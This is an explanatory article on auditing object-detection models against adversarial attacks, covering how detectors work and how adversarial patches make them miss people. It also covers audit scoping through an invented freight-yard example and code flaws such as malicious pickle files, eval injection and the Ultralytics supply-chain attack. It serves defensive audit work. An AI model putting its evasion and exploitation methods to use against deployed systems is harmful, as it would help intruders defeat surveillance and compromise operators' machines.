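# Security audits of object-detection models: testing deployed vision systems against adversarial attacks

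## Object detectors, adversarial attacks and what an audit adds

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds chosen kinds of objects, such as people, cars or traffic signs, in an image and outputs a box around each one, with a class label and a confidence score. Surveillance cameras, driver-assistance systems and robots run such models, often on live video. An attacker can compute a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the detector fail. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A security audit tests whether a particular detector, in a particular use, withstands a specified attacker. Anyone who runs or judges such an audit needs to know how the detector produces its boxes, because an attacker can interfere at nearly every step.

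### From image to boxes

A detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Many models cover the image with preset "anchor" boxes of various shapes and sizes, then adjust them. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides detectors by their number of stages. A one-stage detector, such as most YOLO models, predicts positions and labels in a single pass. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain objects, then uses a second network to refine and classify them. *DPatch* (2018), an early paper on attacking detectors, reports that Faster R-CNN generates roughly 20,000 regions for classification.

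For each candidate box, the network computes coordinates and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. Some models add an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Whoever deploys the detector sets a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 removes a box from the output, so an attacker often needs only to move a score across the threshold.

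The boxes that pass usually include several on the same object. To find duplicates, the software measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, discards every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the next box left. With a limit of 0.5, NMS would discard the lower-scoring of the two squares. It can also discard a correct box when two pedestrians overlap heavily in the image, so the detector can miss one of them even without an attack.

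Some detectors don't use NMS. DETR (2020) predicts a set of boxes directly, and YOLOv10 brought NMS-free operation to the YOLO family. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a current model range that also works without NMS. An auditor has to establish whether the detector in use has this step, because an attack that exploits NMS does not apply to a detector without it.

### Mean average precision

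Developers usually report a detector's accuracy as mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn reference box reaches a set value, commonly 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector found. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) explains that varying the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision (AP) for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes.

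Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector outputs five "pedestrian" boxes, ranked here by confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

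The fourth pedestrian never gets a box. The usual calculation smooths the curve by giving each recall level the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Precision is then 1 for recall up to 0.50, 0.75 for recall between 0.50 and 0.75, and 0 above that. The area under the curve, which is the AP for pedestrians, is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If the same detector has an AP of 0.90 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.79.

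Conventions for calculating and naming AP differ enough to matter when two reports disagree. The PASCAL convention samples the precision-recall curve at 11 recall points and the COCO convention at 101, according to *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020). The pedestrian AP above is 0.682 by the first method and 0.691 by the second. A common COCO figure also averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. *DART* (2024) points out that this average can never exceed the AP at 0.50 alone. Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for the average over IoU thresholds, and their "AP" is already averaged over classes.

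mAP has a worse defect for security work because AP depends only on the order of the scores. If an attacker lowers the score of the third pedestrian found from 0.60 to 0.40, the ranking in the table stays the same, and so does the AP, but a product that runs at a threshold of 0.5 no longer detects that pedestrian.

### Why a small alteration can flip the output

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels consists of about 1.2 million numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. In a simplified detector, raising any one of them by one level moves the raw score for "pedestrian" by one millionth, up for some numbers and down for others. Random noise of two levels barely changes the score because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the direction for each number can shift every number by two levels in whichever direction lowers the score, reducing it by about 2.5 in total.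 Under the standard (logistic) conversion from raw score to confidence, that takes a detection from 0.80 to 0.26. Few people would notice a change of two levels. Real networks are more complex, but over small changes they behave similarly enough for the method to work. The model's gradient gives the direction for each number, which is why access to it helps an attacker so much.

An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one area of the scene. *DetectorGuard* (2021) contrasts the usual attack, which makes a small change across the whole image, with a patch attack, which can make any change within a restricted region. A 40-by-40-pixel patch, a size that worked in *DPatch*, covers less than half a percent of a 640-by-640 image. But its pixels can take any value, and the network's deeper layers combine information from wide areas, so the patch can affect boxes well outside its edges. This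 may partly explain why one experiment found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each internal feature in Faster R-CNN draws on a smaller part of the image than in YOLOv4.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test, the tester has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the system's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the alteration on a substitute model and uses it against the target. The American standards agency NIST (2025) acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies them as a way to test a system against the worst case. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes existing patches as still limited in their transfer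 to detectors with other architectures.

### Four things an attacker may want

A **hiding attack** makes the detector miss an object that is present. The attacker has to lower the objectness or class score of every candidate box on the object below the threshold, because the detector still detects the object if one box stays above it.

**Invent.** An appearing attack does the reverse, and raises scores where nothing stands until the detector reports an object.

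**Mislabel.** Here the box stays but the wrong class outscores the right one, so that a stop sign becomes, say, a speed-limit sign.

A **misplacement** attack leaves the label right but moves or reshapes the box. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) defines success as leaving no box of the correct class with an IoU of 0.5 or more with the object. A box of the right size that slides sideways must shift by more than a third of its width to meet this criterion. An object with no box at all also meets it, and some attacks in the study succeeded this way, so a success rate for misplacement may include hidden objects.

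A much smaller shift can still do harm. Vehicles link detections from frame to frame with a tracker, which estimates each object's speed and direction. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes an attack that replaces the true box around a car ahead with a similar, slightly displaced one. The tracker matches the false box to the same car and calculates a false velocity. One manipulated frame can be enough to cause this, though according to the paper the tracker may recover if the deviation is too small.

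Some attackers want to slow a detector down rather than make it give wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack that fabricates so many boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes, slows the whole system.

### Early history

The first attacks were digital. From 2014 Christian Szegedy and others used gradients to craft faint alterations that misled image classifiers, models that give a whole image a single label. Brown and colleagues later produced a printable patch that misled a classifier when attached to an object. The same patch failed against detectors such as Faster R-CNN. *DPatch* attributes this failure to the thousands of regions that a detector classifies separately, and describes a patch that overcomes it by attacking box positions and labels together, still in digital images. Around the same time, other groups began to attack detectors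 with printed patterns. *DetectorGuard* lists several attacks on traffic-sign detectors, a rigid patch by Thys and colleagues that hides the person carrying it, and later T-shirts with the same purpose.

### Benchmarks, tests, red-team exercises and audits

People use these words loosely, and the looseness causes trouble when a buyer or regulator takes one kind of result for another.

Nguyen and colleagues ran openly available attacks against a range of popular detectors because the published results could not be compared fairly. The papers used different detectors, images, metrics and query limits. Such a benchmark can help a buyer choose a model to start from, but it doesn't cover the buyer's own camera, retrained weights or confidence threshold.

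In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches optimised on the detector YOLOv9 cut the victim detector's mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. This is a severe result for patches pasted digitally onto those photographs, but judging whether it rules out a given surveillance system also requires other evidence.

A red-team exercise looks for any way to compromise a system. *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, by Ashley, Brennen and colleagues, describes ten attacks on a system that photographs aircraft and uses the aircraft's own radio signals to label the pictures. The team spoofed GPS and those radio signals, poisoned training data and attacked the model. IQT Labs calls the project an audit, and it did examine wider questions such as bias in the collected images, but the ten attacks are red-team work. An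 attacker can also compromise a system without using an image. Trail of Bits' *YOLOv7* (2023), a security firm's code review, lists 12 issues, five of them high-severity, including that an untrusted pre-trained model could run an attacker's code.

An auditor judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) define a robustness claim as a statement that a named system will maintain a specified behaviour under specified conditions, to a specified criterion. Test results are one kind of evidence for such a claim, along with logs, documentation and development records. They say the auditor must also state the scope and limits of the judgement.

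In 2023, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues worked through a small example in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. They came from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜViT. For each requirement, they chose the parameters, described the procedure and gave a pass or fail. One requirement limited the worst-case error of a traffic-sign classifier, which needed an accuracy above 90% to pass. It failed both tests, with an accuracy of about 79% on 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain and about 21% under a digital white-box attack. Another requirement was that the training and test data be independent. The auditors checked this by reading the code and documentation, without running an attack, and gave it a pass.

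The model in the example only classified signs, on the assumption that a separate detector had already found them. The paper presents the 90% bar as an illustration that domain experts would have to justify in a real case, and it considers physical attacks a larger threat than the digital one used in the example. According to the paper, no AI-specific audit standard existed for vehicles when it was written. Germany's BSI has since published a draft general framework for auditing AI systems, open for comment until 31 August 2026, according to *A5* (2026) by the consultancy usd.

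### Attacks and bad weather

The rain and the attack in that audit test different things. The rain does not depend on the model behind the camera, and its effect on the score is closer to that of the random noise described earlier, with many pushes that partly cancel. An attacker searches for the alteration that this model handles worst. The 79% and 21% figures do not show how much worse attacks are in general, because no common scale relates the strength of the simulated rain to the strength of the attack. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. A detector that copes with fog and blur may still fail against a patch, and vice versa.

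A printed patch also has to work despite the effects of printing, the camera, distance, angle and changing light, as *AdvScene* (2026) points out. Results from real scenes conflict. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. In *ARMOR* (2026), a printed patch on a car roof in a side street was nearly as effective as its digital version. Both papers concern detection from above, but their scenes and patches differ, so an auditor could not cite either one as proof that another aerial detector is safe or vulnerable.

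## Setting the scope of the audit

Before testing starts, the auditor and the operator agree in writing on the claim to test, the attacker to assume and the result that counts as a pass. These choices can decide the verdict. Two equally skilled teams may disagree about the same detector because one counts missed people in single images and the other counts intruders who get past an alarm.

The claim "Our camera is safe against adversarial patches" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which patches, how the attacker uses them or how many misses the owner would accept. Owotogbe and colleagues give an example of a testable robustness claim: an image classifier keeps a specified minimum accuracy when noise of a stated severity affects the test images. A security claim needs to be as precise and must also describe the attacker.

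### An invented example: the freight yard

The freight yard in this example and all its figures are invented. A camera watches the ground in front of the yard's fence. The operator has divided this ground into ten distance bands, and anyone walking up to the fence crosses all ten. An alarm sounds if the detector reports a person in any band. The operator took a detector with publicly available weights and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on pictures from the yard.

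The audit assumes that the intruder cannot touch the camera. It tests the claim that when one person walks up to the fence in daylight carrying any printed sheet of 40 by 40 cm, the installed system sounds the alarm on more than 90% of approaches. The system passes if the tests support this claim with 95% confidence.

### The object under test

The auditor could test the weights alone, the weights inside the operator's software, or the whole installation with its camera and alarm. Suppose testers stage 100 approaches, each crossing ten bands, and the detector misses the person in 700 of the 1,000 crossings. An audit of the model alone would report a 70% failure rate however those misses were distributed. If the detector catches the person in three bands on every approach, the alarm sounds all 100 times. If it catches the person in all ten bands on 30 approaches and in none on the other 70,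 then 70 intruders reach the fence without setting off the alarm.

Owotogbe and colleagues count setting the scope among the main difficulties of robustness auditing. Failures can arise from the way components interact, so it is hard to know whether testing the model alone is enough. The German security agency BSI takes a similarly wide view and maps the auditability of an AI system along several dimensions, including how the system is embedded and the ambient conditions of its use (BSI 2023).

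Small details of the installation can also affect the results. If the software shrinks a picture from 1,920 to 640 pixels in width, a sheet that spanned 60 pixels spans only 20, and the fine detail of its pattern disappears. Tests on the full-size pictures would then measure a different system from the one in use. An operator might also change the alarm rule later to reduce false alarms, for example by requiring detections in two neighbouring bands, and the same detector would then raise fewer alarms.

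The scope lists the exact weights file, software version, confidence threshold, camera settings and alarm rule. If the operator changes any of them, someone has to judge whether the audit result still applies.

### The attacker

The threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy for describing attacks. The OECD's entry on that taxonomy, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), lists the same three attributes and the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. NIST (2025) announced yearly revisions, but the OECD entry, updated in May 2026, still describes the edition of March 2025.

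The intruder with the sheet attacks a finished system, but someone else could have attacked it during training. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* gives the example of an attacker who slips mislabelled pictures of traffic signs bearing a yellow sticky note into the training data. The finished model misreads signs that carry such a note but works normally on all others, so testers are unlikely to notice. BSI considers such attacks more likely where developers use data or pre-trained models from outside, as the freight-yard operator did. Testers would probably never find a planted trigger by staging approaches with ordinary printed sheets, however many they staged.

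The scope should define the attacker's goal just as carefully. The intruder wants to reach the fence without setting off an alarm, and succeeds if the sheet makes the detector either miss a person or label them as a dog, so the audit has to count both. A system that withstands the sheet may still be vulnerable to an attacker who wants false alarms and puts up a poster that makes the detector report people night after night until the guards switch the system off.

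The scope should state how much the intruder knows about the model, because the audit's result can depend on it. Anyone can download the public weights and use them as the surrogate in a transfer attack. The fine-tuned weights are stored on the operator's computers, where an employee or contractor might copy them. Suppose a sheet built on the fine-tuned weights gets 30% of approaches past the alarm, and one built on the public weights gets 4%. The system would then fail an audit that assumes an insider but may well pass one that assumes an outsider. The freight-yard scope assumes an outsider. It should also state how often that outsider may rehearse, because anyone who can hear the alarm learns something from each attempt. If a guard responds to every alarm, a limit of a few rehearsals seems reasonable.

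#### Physical reach and budget

Researchers often limit a digital attack by a norm, a single number for the size of the change across all pixels. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, cite the objection that such limits can be of little use for practical security. In the freight yard, for example, the intruder cannot alter the pixels of the ground or the fence, and does not need to keep the pattern on the sheet faint. A limit in centimetres therefore describes this attacker better than a limit on changes in brightness.

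The sheet size chosen makes a large difference. If a person fills a box 1.75 m high and 0.5 m wide, a 40 by 40 cm sheet has about 18% of the box's area. An 80 by 80 cm sheet has 73%, and a blank piece of cardboard that size might hide the intruder about as well as any pattern. An audit that allowed the larger sheet would partly test whether the detector can recognise someone behind a board.

The budget should also include money and skill, though they are harder to estimate. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published attack that computes a patch to make a traffic-sign classifier report a sign of the attacker's choice. The attack optimises the patch over 100 altered versions of the picture to prepare it for real viewing conditions. Its success rate is the share of such versions that fool the model.

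The published code reached 77.53%, and the researchers' own version reached 75.37%. With a different set of alterations, the average dropped to 54.97%. In a further digital test, they combined rotation with changes of hue, brightness, saturation and perspective, and success fell from 0.70 to between 0.07 and 0.18, depending on the combination. In the laboratory, with a real stop sign and patches printed on ordinary paper, a small change of camera angle could determine whether the attack worked.

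They concluded that nobody could easily carry out such an attack on a real road without considerable resources and knowledge. They also repeated an argument from earlier work that the elaborate attack is less likely if an attacker can get the same effect more easily, for instance by altering the sign at random.

I would not let an operator rely too heavily on this result. The study covered one attack on a classifier, in 2023, and the drop to 54.97% shows that this patch suited the alterations it was built for. An intruder who has photographed the freight yard can build a sheet for its particular camera angle and light. Each attack also takes less work if one person designs a sheet that works against many systems fine-tuned from the same public weights. Hamon and Junklewitz similarly note that their estimate of the threat to vehicles would change substantially if an attacker could strike a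 whole fleet.

### The auditor's access

The auditor's access is separate from the attacker's knowledge. Besides black-box and white-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues include "outside-the-box" access, with which the auditor may also see code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

An auditor usually needs more access than the assumed attacker has. The attacker may spend months designing an adversarial sheet, while the auditor has perhaps two weeks, and access to the model's weights makes up for some of the missing time. The weights also help explain why an attack failed. If an auditor with only black-box access finds no working sheet, the detector may be robust or the search may have been poor, and the outputs alone rarely show which.

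In the freight yard, the auditor receives the fine-tuned weights and the training records, and may stage approaches at the fence. The audit report must then separate results for sheets built on the public weights, which test the claim about an outsider, from results for sheets built on the fine-tuned weights, which show what an insider could do. Success with the fine-tuned weights would not by itself refute the claim about an outsider, although the operator would surely want to know about it.

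### What the audit leaves out

Every audit leaves out some attacks, and attackers can still use them. For example, BSI describes attackers who project a traffic sign onto a building or show one on an electronic billboard. The image looks the same to the camera as a metal sign, so the system needs information from the surroundings to tell them apart. An audit limited to adversarial patches would miss this attack, which requires no gradients or optimised pattern and may be easier to carry out than a patch attack.

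The freight-yard claim covers one person walking upright in daylight. It does not cover someone who crawls, comes at night or cuts the camera's power. It also excludes software flaws and tampered weights, which call for a review of the code and model files. An exclusion is easier to defend if the scope states the reason for it and who handles the risk instead, as in "Night is excluded because guards patrol after dark."

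### The acceptance criterion

The 95% in the freight-yard criterion limits the risk that a system passes by luck. If 10% or more of all such approaches really went unnoticed, the test should pass the system at most one time in twenty. This 95% is unrelated to the detector's confidence scores. An observed miss rate just under 10% is therefore not enough to pass, because a system that misses 12% of approaches in the long run would still miss nine or fewer in a test of 100 roughly one time in five.

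The criterion also depends on which approaches are counted. Suppose 2% of daytime approaches and 30% of night-time approaches trigger no alarm. A test with 80 daytime and 20 night-time approaches would have an expected miss rate of 7.6%, but an intruder who chose to come at night would have a 30% chance of going undetected. Limiting the claim to daylight avoids mixing the two rates, but the claim then doesn't cover night-time approaches.

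Averaging over sheets also hides the most effective one. If three sheets get 2%, 5% and 17% of approaches past the alarm, the average is 8%, but an intruder who has tried all three will carry the third. The freight-yard criterion therefore applies to the sheet that performs best in preliminary tests, which the auditor chooses before the counted approaches begin.

The detector could also pass the audit just by having its confidence threshold set near zero. It would then sound the alarm for every fox and plastic bag, and so miss no intruder. The scope therefore fixes the threshold at the value the yard uses every day. An operator who also wanted a claim about false alarms would need a second criterion.

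Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that conventional vehicle rules test a few conditions and set pass marks only for those. Newer rules for driver assistance and automated driving require systems to perform across a range of conditions, without limiting the possible test cases. The researchers warn that a system tuned to standardised test targets could still fail with pedestrians whose clothing or appearance differs from the targets. The freight-yard auditor can publish the pass mark and the size of the sheet in advance, but should keep the patterns secret until the test.

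The complete scope fits in a short table.

| Decision | Choice for the invented freight yard |
|---|---|
| Object under test | The installed camera, software, fine-tuned weights, threshold and alarm rule |
| Behaviour and conditions | An alarm when one person walks up to the fence in daylight |
| Attacker's goal | To reach the fence without an alarm |
| Attacker's knowledge | The public weights, but not the fine-tuned ones |
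| Reach and budget | One printed sheet of 40 by 40 cm; no contact with the camera |
| Auditor's access | Fine-tuned weights, training records and staged approaches |
| Outside this claim | Night, crawling, power cuts, software flaws and tampered weights |
| Acceptance criterion | With 95% confidence, fewer than 10% of approaches pass without an alarm |

### A trial by BSI, ZF and TÜV Informationstechnik

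The German trial by Alagarswamy and colleagues shows how an auditor can turn a general requirement into a test. The team drew up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles by adapting existing safety and security standards. They rated each requirement as "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended" for each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest, and depend on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how severe the injuries could be.

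The requirements that apply therefore depend partly on how the vehicle uses the model's output. A traffic-sign assistant that only informs the driver carries little risk. The team assumed that an assistant whose output helps to regulate the car's speed might receive level A, and selected requirements on that basis. However, the grading made little difference in the published example, because all three of its requirements are highly recommended at every level.

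Requirement 7 shows how much depends on the first of the three steps, in which the auditors choose and justify the parameters. It specifies only that performance must stay within the "allowed worst-case error". The auditors chose the 90% accuracy threshold and the two worst cases, heavy rain and a digital attack, and the model failed on both.

The model failed under attack but did better on Requirement 33, which requires an explanation of its decisions. The auditors specified that a decision should depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output, on 60 images for each of the 43 classes. The highlighted areas lay mainly at the centre of the image, and the auditors passed the model, though they had set no numerical limit for this judgement.

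The procedure is worth copying, but the figures have limited value for anyone auditing a detector. The team considered ten uses of AI in vehicles, including the detection of road users, and chose traffic signs partly because they were simpler to test. They applied the illustrative 90% threshold to the sign classifier alone, although they list Requirement 7 as a requirement for the entire system. They trained the model without the common practice of augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, so its weakness in the rain is not surprising. They also give no accuracy for the same pictures in clear weather, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the rain caused.

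The attack budget is harder to interpret. The auditors used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps along the gradient and pulls the result back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. They give the limit as 0.3, but neither the norm nor the pixel scale. At least three readings are possible:

- If 0.3 limits the change to each number on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack can shift every number by up to 76 of 255 brightness levels, which anyone would notice.
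- If the software first divides the numbers by a standard deviation of, say, 0.25, the same limit allows about 19 levels.
- If 0.3 limits the square root of the summed squared changes, an image of 32 by 32 pixels allows only about 1.4 levels per number when the attack spreads the change evenly.

The accuracy of about 21% under attack could reflect an obvious alteration or an almost invisible one. An auditor who writes "0.3" in a scope should also state the norm, the scale and the image size. The team did no physical tests and named tests with real hardware as a next step.

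### The follow-up project

eeNews Europe reported the original plan, which was to apply the requirements to two uses in a second project and then write a modular technical guideline. That second project, AIMobilityAudit, again involved BSI, ZF and TÜV Informationstechnik. According to B2B Cyber Security, it was to develop concrete test criteria and run until September 2024.

In January 2025 BSI submitted a technical guideline titled *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* to the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles. The guideline is probably the main published result of the AIMobilityAudit project. The document listing does not name the project, but *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, by the consultancy ADVISORI, credits it with a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria, which closely matches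 the guideline's title. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline among the documents for the meeting's item on AI, but this does not make it a binding rule.

BSI's more recent draft framework for AI audits, A5, is broader still. usd describes A5's first criteria as a baseline that does not depend on the technology or the application. An auditor using it for the freight yard would still have to decide the size of the sheet and how many silent approaches to allow.

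### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues asked what a framework for robustness audits should support, regardless of the system being audited. They kept 74 of 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from them, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and the researchers classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported.

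This is good evidence that practitioners consider the list relevant. It is less useful to an auditor who has two weeks and a fixed fee and must decide what to leave out, because nearly every item had strong support. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits, so the study does not show whether auditors who follow the list find more weaknesses than those who do not.

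The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, so the survey has no ratings for it. It concerns external components and supply-chain dependencies, and applies directly to the freight yard, where the operator built the detector on weights that someone else trained.

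## Reviewing the code, model files and image pipeline

The freight-yard claim excludes software flaws and tampered weights, but an intruder who can exploit them doesn't need a printed sheet. Someone who controls the computer behind the camera can raise the confidence threshold, replace the live picture with a recording or mute the alarm. Brennen points out in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that attackers often take the easiest way into a system, and that where a model runs and how people reach it can matter more than the model itself.

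Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, warn that traditional IT security assessments often overlook attackers who want to change an AI system's outputs rather than gain wider access to a network. For example, a tester looking for ways to gain administrator rights might not report that any employee's account can overwrite the model's weights file.

### The 2023 review of YOLOv7

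Trail of Bits spent four engineer-weeks on the YOLOv7 code (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*, 2023). Two consultants first read the papers and documentation, mapped how data moves through the system and listed who might attack it. According to Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, they identified twelve threat scenarios involving a compromised dataset, host computer or YOLO process. Two other consultants then examined a single version of the code. They ran Semgrep and CodeQL, which search source code for risky patterns, and read the most exposed parts themselves.

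The consultants rated five of their 12 findings as high severity, two as medium, four as low and one as informational. They concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. But they also rated 11 of the findings, including all five high-severity ones, as difficult to exploit, which on their scale means that the attacker needs privileged access, complex technical knowledge or some further weakness. The severity rating describes the damage once a malicious file or setting has reached the victim's machine. How easily an attacker can get it there depends on the deployment, and the consultants did not study a particular one. In the freight yard, it would be fairly easy if staff downloaded weights from unverified sources.

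The consultants did not measure resistance to adversarial images. Repairing all 12 flaws would make the program safer, but it might still miss a person with an adversarial patch just as often. The consultants also lacked the time to compare every model component with the papers that define it.

Trail of Bits contacted the maintainers four times between May and July 2023 and received no reply. The flaws were still there on 15 November 2023, when the firm published its findings and a proposed fix for one of the flaws. By then the project had more than 3,000 forks (copies that other people maintain separately). A fix to the original does not automatically reach the forks, so an auditor has to inspect the installed copy.

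### Model files that run code

YOLOv7 saves its models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, some of which can call any Python function, so opening the file can run an attacker's program. Crighton and colleagues describe a file that steals the victim's credentials and then loads a working detector, so that nobody notices anything wrong.

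The code that read the configuration files had a related flaw. These files list the network's layers as text, and the code passed parts of that text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker could replace a list of numbers with a command. A saved model can contain the same configuration, and a person is much less likely to spot the change there.

One remedy is to store the weights in a format such as safetensors, which holds no executable code. Another is to load files in PyTorch's restricted mode, which accepts only arrays of numbers and a few other basic types. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, though PyTorch still recommends the unrestricted mode for old files that contain a whole model.

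An auditor can't tell from the PyTorch version alone which mode a detector uses. In a copy of Ultralytics code on Hugging Face, the loading function turns the restriction off by default. Ultralytics added safer loading in version 8.4.67 of its YOLO package, but users must turn it on.

The restricted mode has also had flaws. MSSP Alert's *Remote Code Execution Bug Found in PyTorch Models* describes a bypass that PyTorch fixed in version 2.6.0. Before version 2.10.0, another flaw let a crafted file corrupt memory and perhaps run code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). The American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of this second flaw on 30 January 2026, according to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). An auditor should still open files of unknown origin only on an isolated machine.

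Later detector code has repeated the `eval` mistake. Aikido's *ultralytics is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025) lists it in Ultralytics versions 8.0.141 to 8.3.225. The maintainers fixed it, unlike the YOLOv7 maintainers in 2023. That advisory describes replacing `eval` throughout the code, but Aikido's *ultralytics is vulnerable to Improper Neutralization of Directives in Dynamically Evaluated Code* (2025) reports a similar flaw that lasted until version 8.3.234.

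Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting ultralytics package* (2025) reports that the package evaluated image-size settings and the metadata of models on a Triton server, a program that runs models for other software, as code. Storing the weights in a safe format would not have protected an operator from an attacker who could write that metadata.

### Decoding and resizing images

YOLOv7's own program for sending images to a Triton server ran very few checks on them. Crighton and colleagues found several places where a malformed image could crash the program by causing a division by zero. The intruder at the freight yard cannot produce such an image by standing in front of the camera, but someone on the camera's network might send one. The auditor should find out what the alarm does when the detector stops. If the alarm handles missing output as though no one were there, crashing the detector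 would hide an intruder as well as a hiding attack would.

An attacker can also exploit resizing. When the yard's software shrinks a picture to a third of its width, each new pixel replaces a three-by-three block. Some methods average the block, while others keep one pixel and discard the rest. If the software keeps one pixel, an attacker who can edit the image file can control everything the detector receives by changing only a ninth of the pixels. A guard looking at the full-size picture may still recognise the original scene. Trail of Bits lists a 2025 talk on using image scaling to attack AI systems in production.

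Attacks that exploit resizing matter mainly for systems that accept uploaded or networked images, since an attacker using a printed sheet has little control over individual pixels. Resizing can also cause errors without an attacker. If the training software averaged each block of pixels and the installed software keeps only one pixel per block, the detector receives images unlike those it was trained on. The auditor can check for this by running the same stored frame through both programs and comparing the pixel values that reach the model.

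### The exported or compressed model

Developers often convert a trained model before installing it. One method, tracing, runs the model on an example input and records the operations. If the code would take a different path for another image, the recording omits that path. YOLOv7's models contained such branches, and Trail of Bits generated an input for which the traced and untraced models gave different outputs. The firm warned that an attacker could design a model that misbehaves only after conversion.

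Compressing a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits makes it faster, but it also shifts the scores slightly and can push a borderline detection below the threshold. The auditor should run the same images through the trained and installed versions and compare the boxes at the threshold used in daily operation. PyTorch has a checker that makes this kind of comparison for traced models, using randomly generated inputs. Close agreement makes a gross conversion error unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the model has no hidden response to a particular image. Later attack tests should use the installed version, because a patch that fails against the trained model may still work against the installed one.

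### Dependencies and update channels

A detector also runs libraries that its developer did not write. In December 2024 an attacker added cryptocurrency-mining software to four releases of the Ultralytics package, which had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The malicious code ran when a program created a YOLO model. It was in the released packages but not in the public source code, as OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) records, so a reviewer who read only the source would have missed it. The first bad release stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

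PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from the index that distributes Python packages, explains how the attacker got in. The attacker tampered with a cache used by the project's build process, which then produced the first two releases. For the other two, the attacker used an old access token that nobody had revoked. PyPI can hold a signed record of where a package was built. Checking for this record would have exposed the releases made with the token, which had none, but not the first two, which came from the official build process.

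PyPI advises developers to pin each dependency to an exact version and checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. This prevents a new malicious release from being installed unnoticed, but it also preserves old flaws. An operator who stayed on the Ultralytics version from just before the attack would have avoided the mining software but kept the `eval` flaw. Somebody has to read the security advisories and decide when to upgrade.

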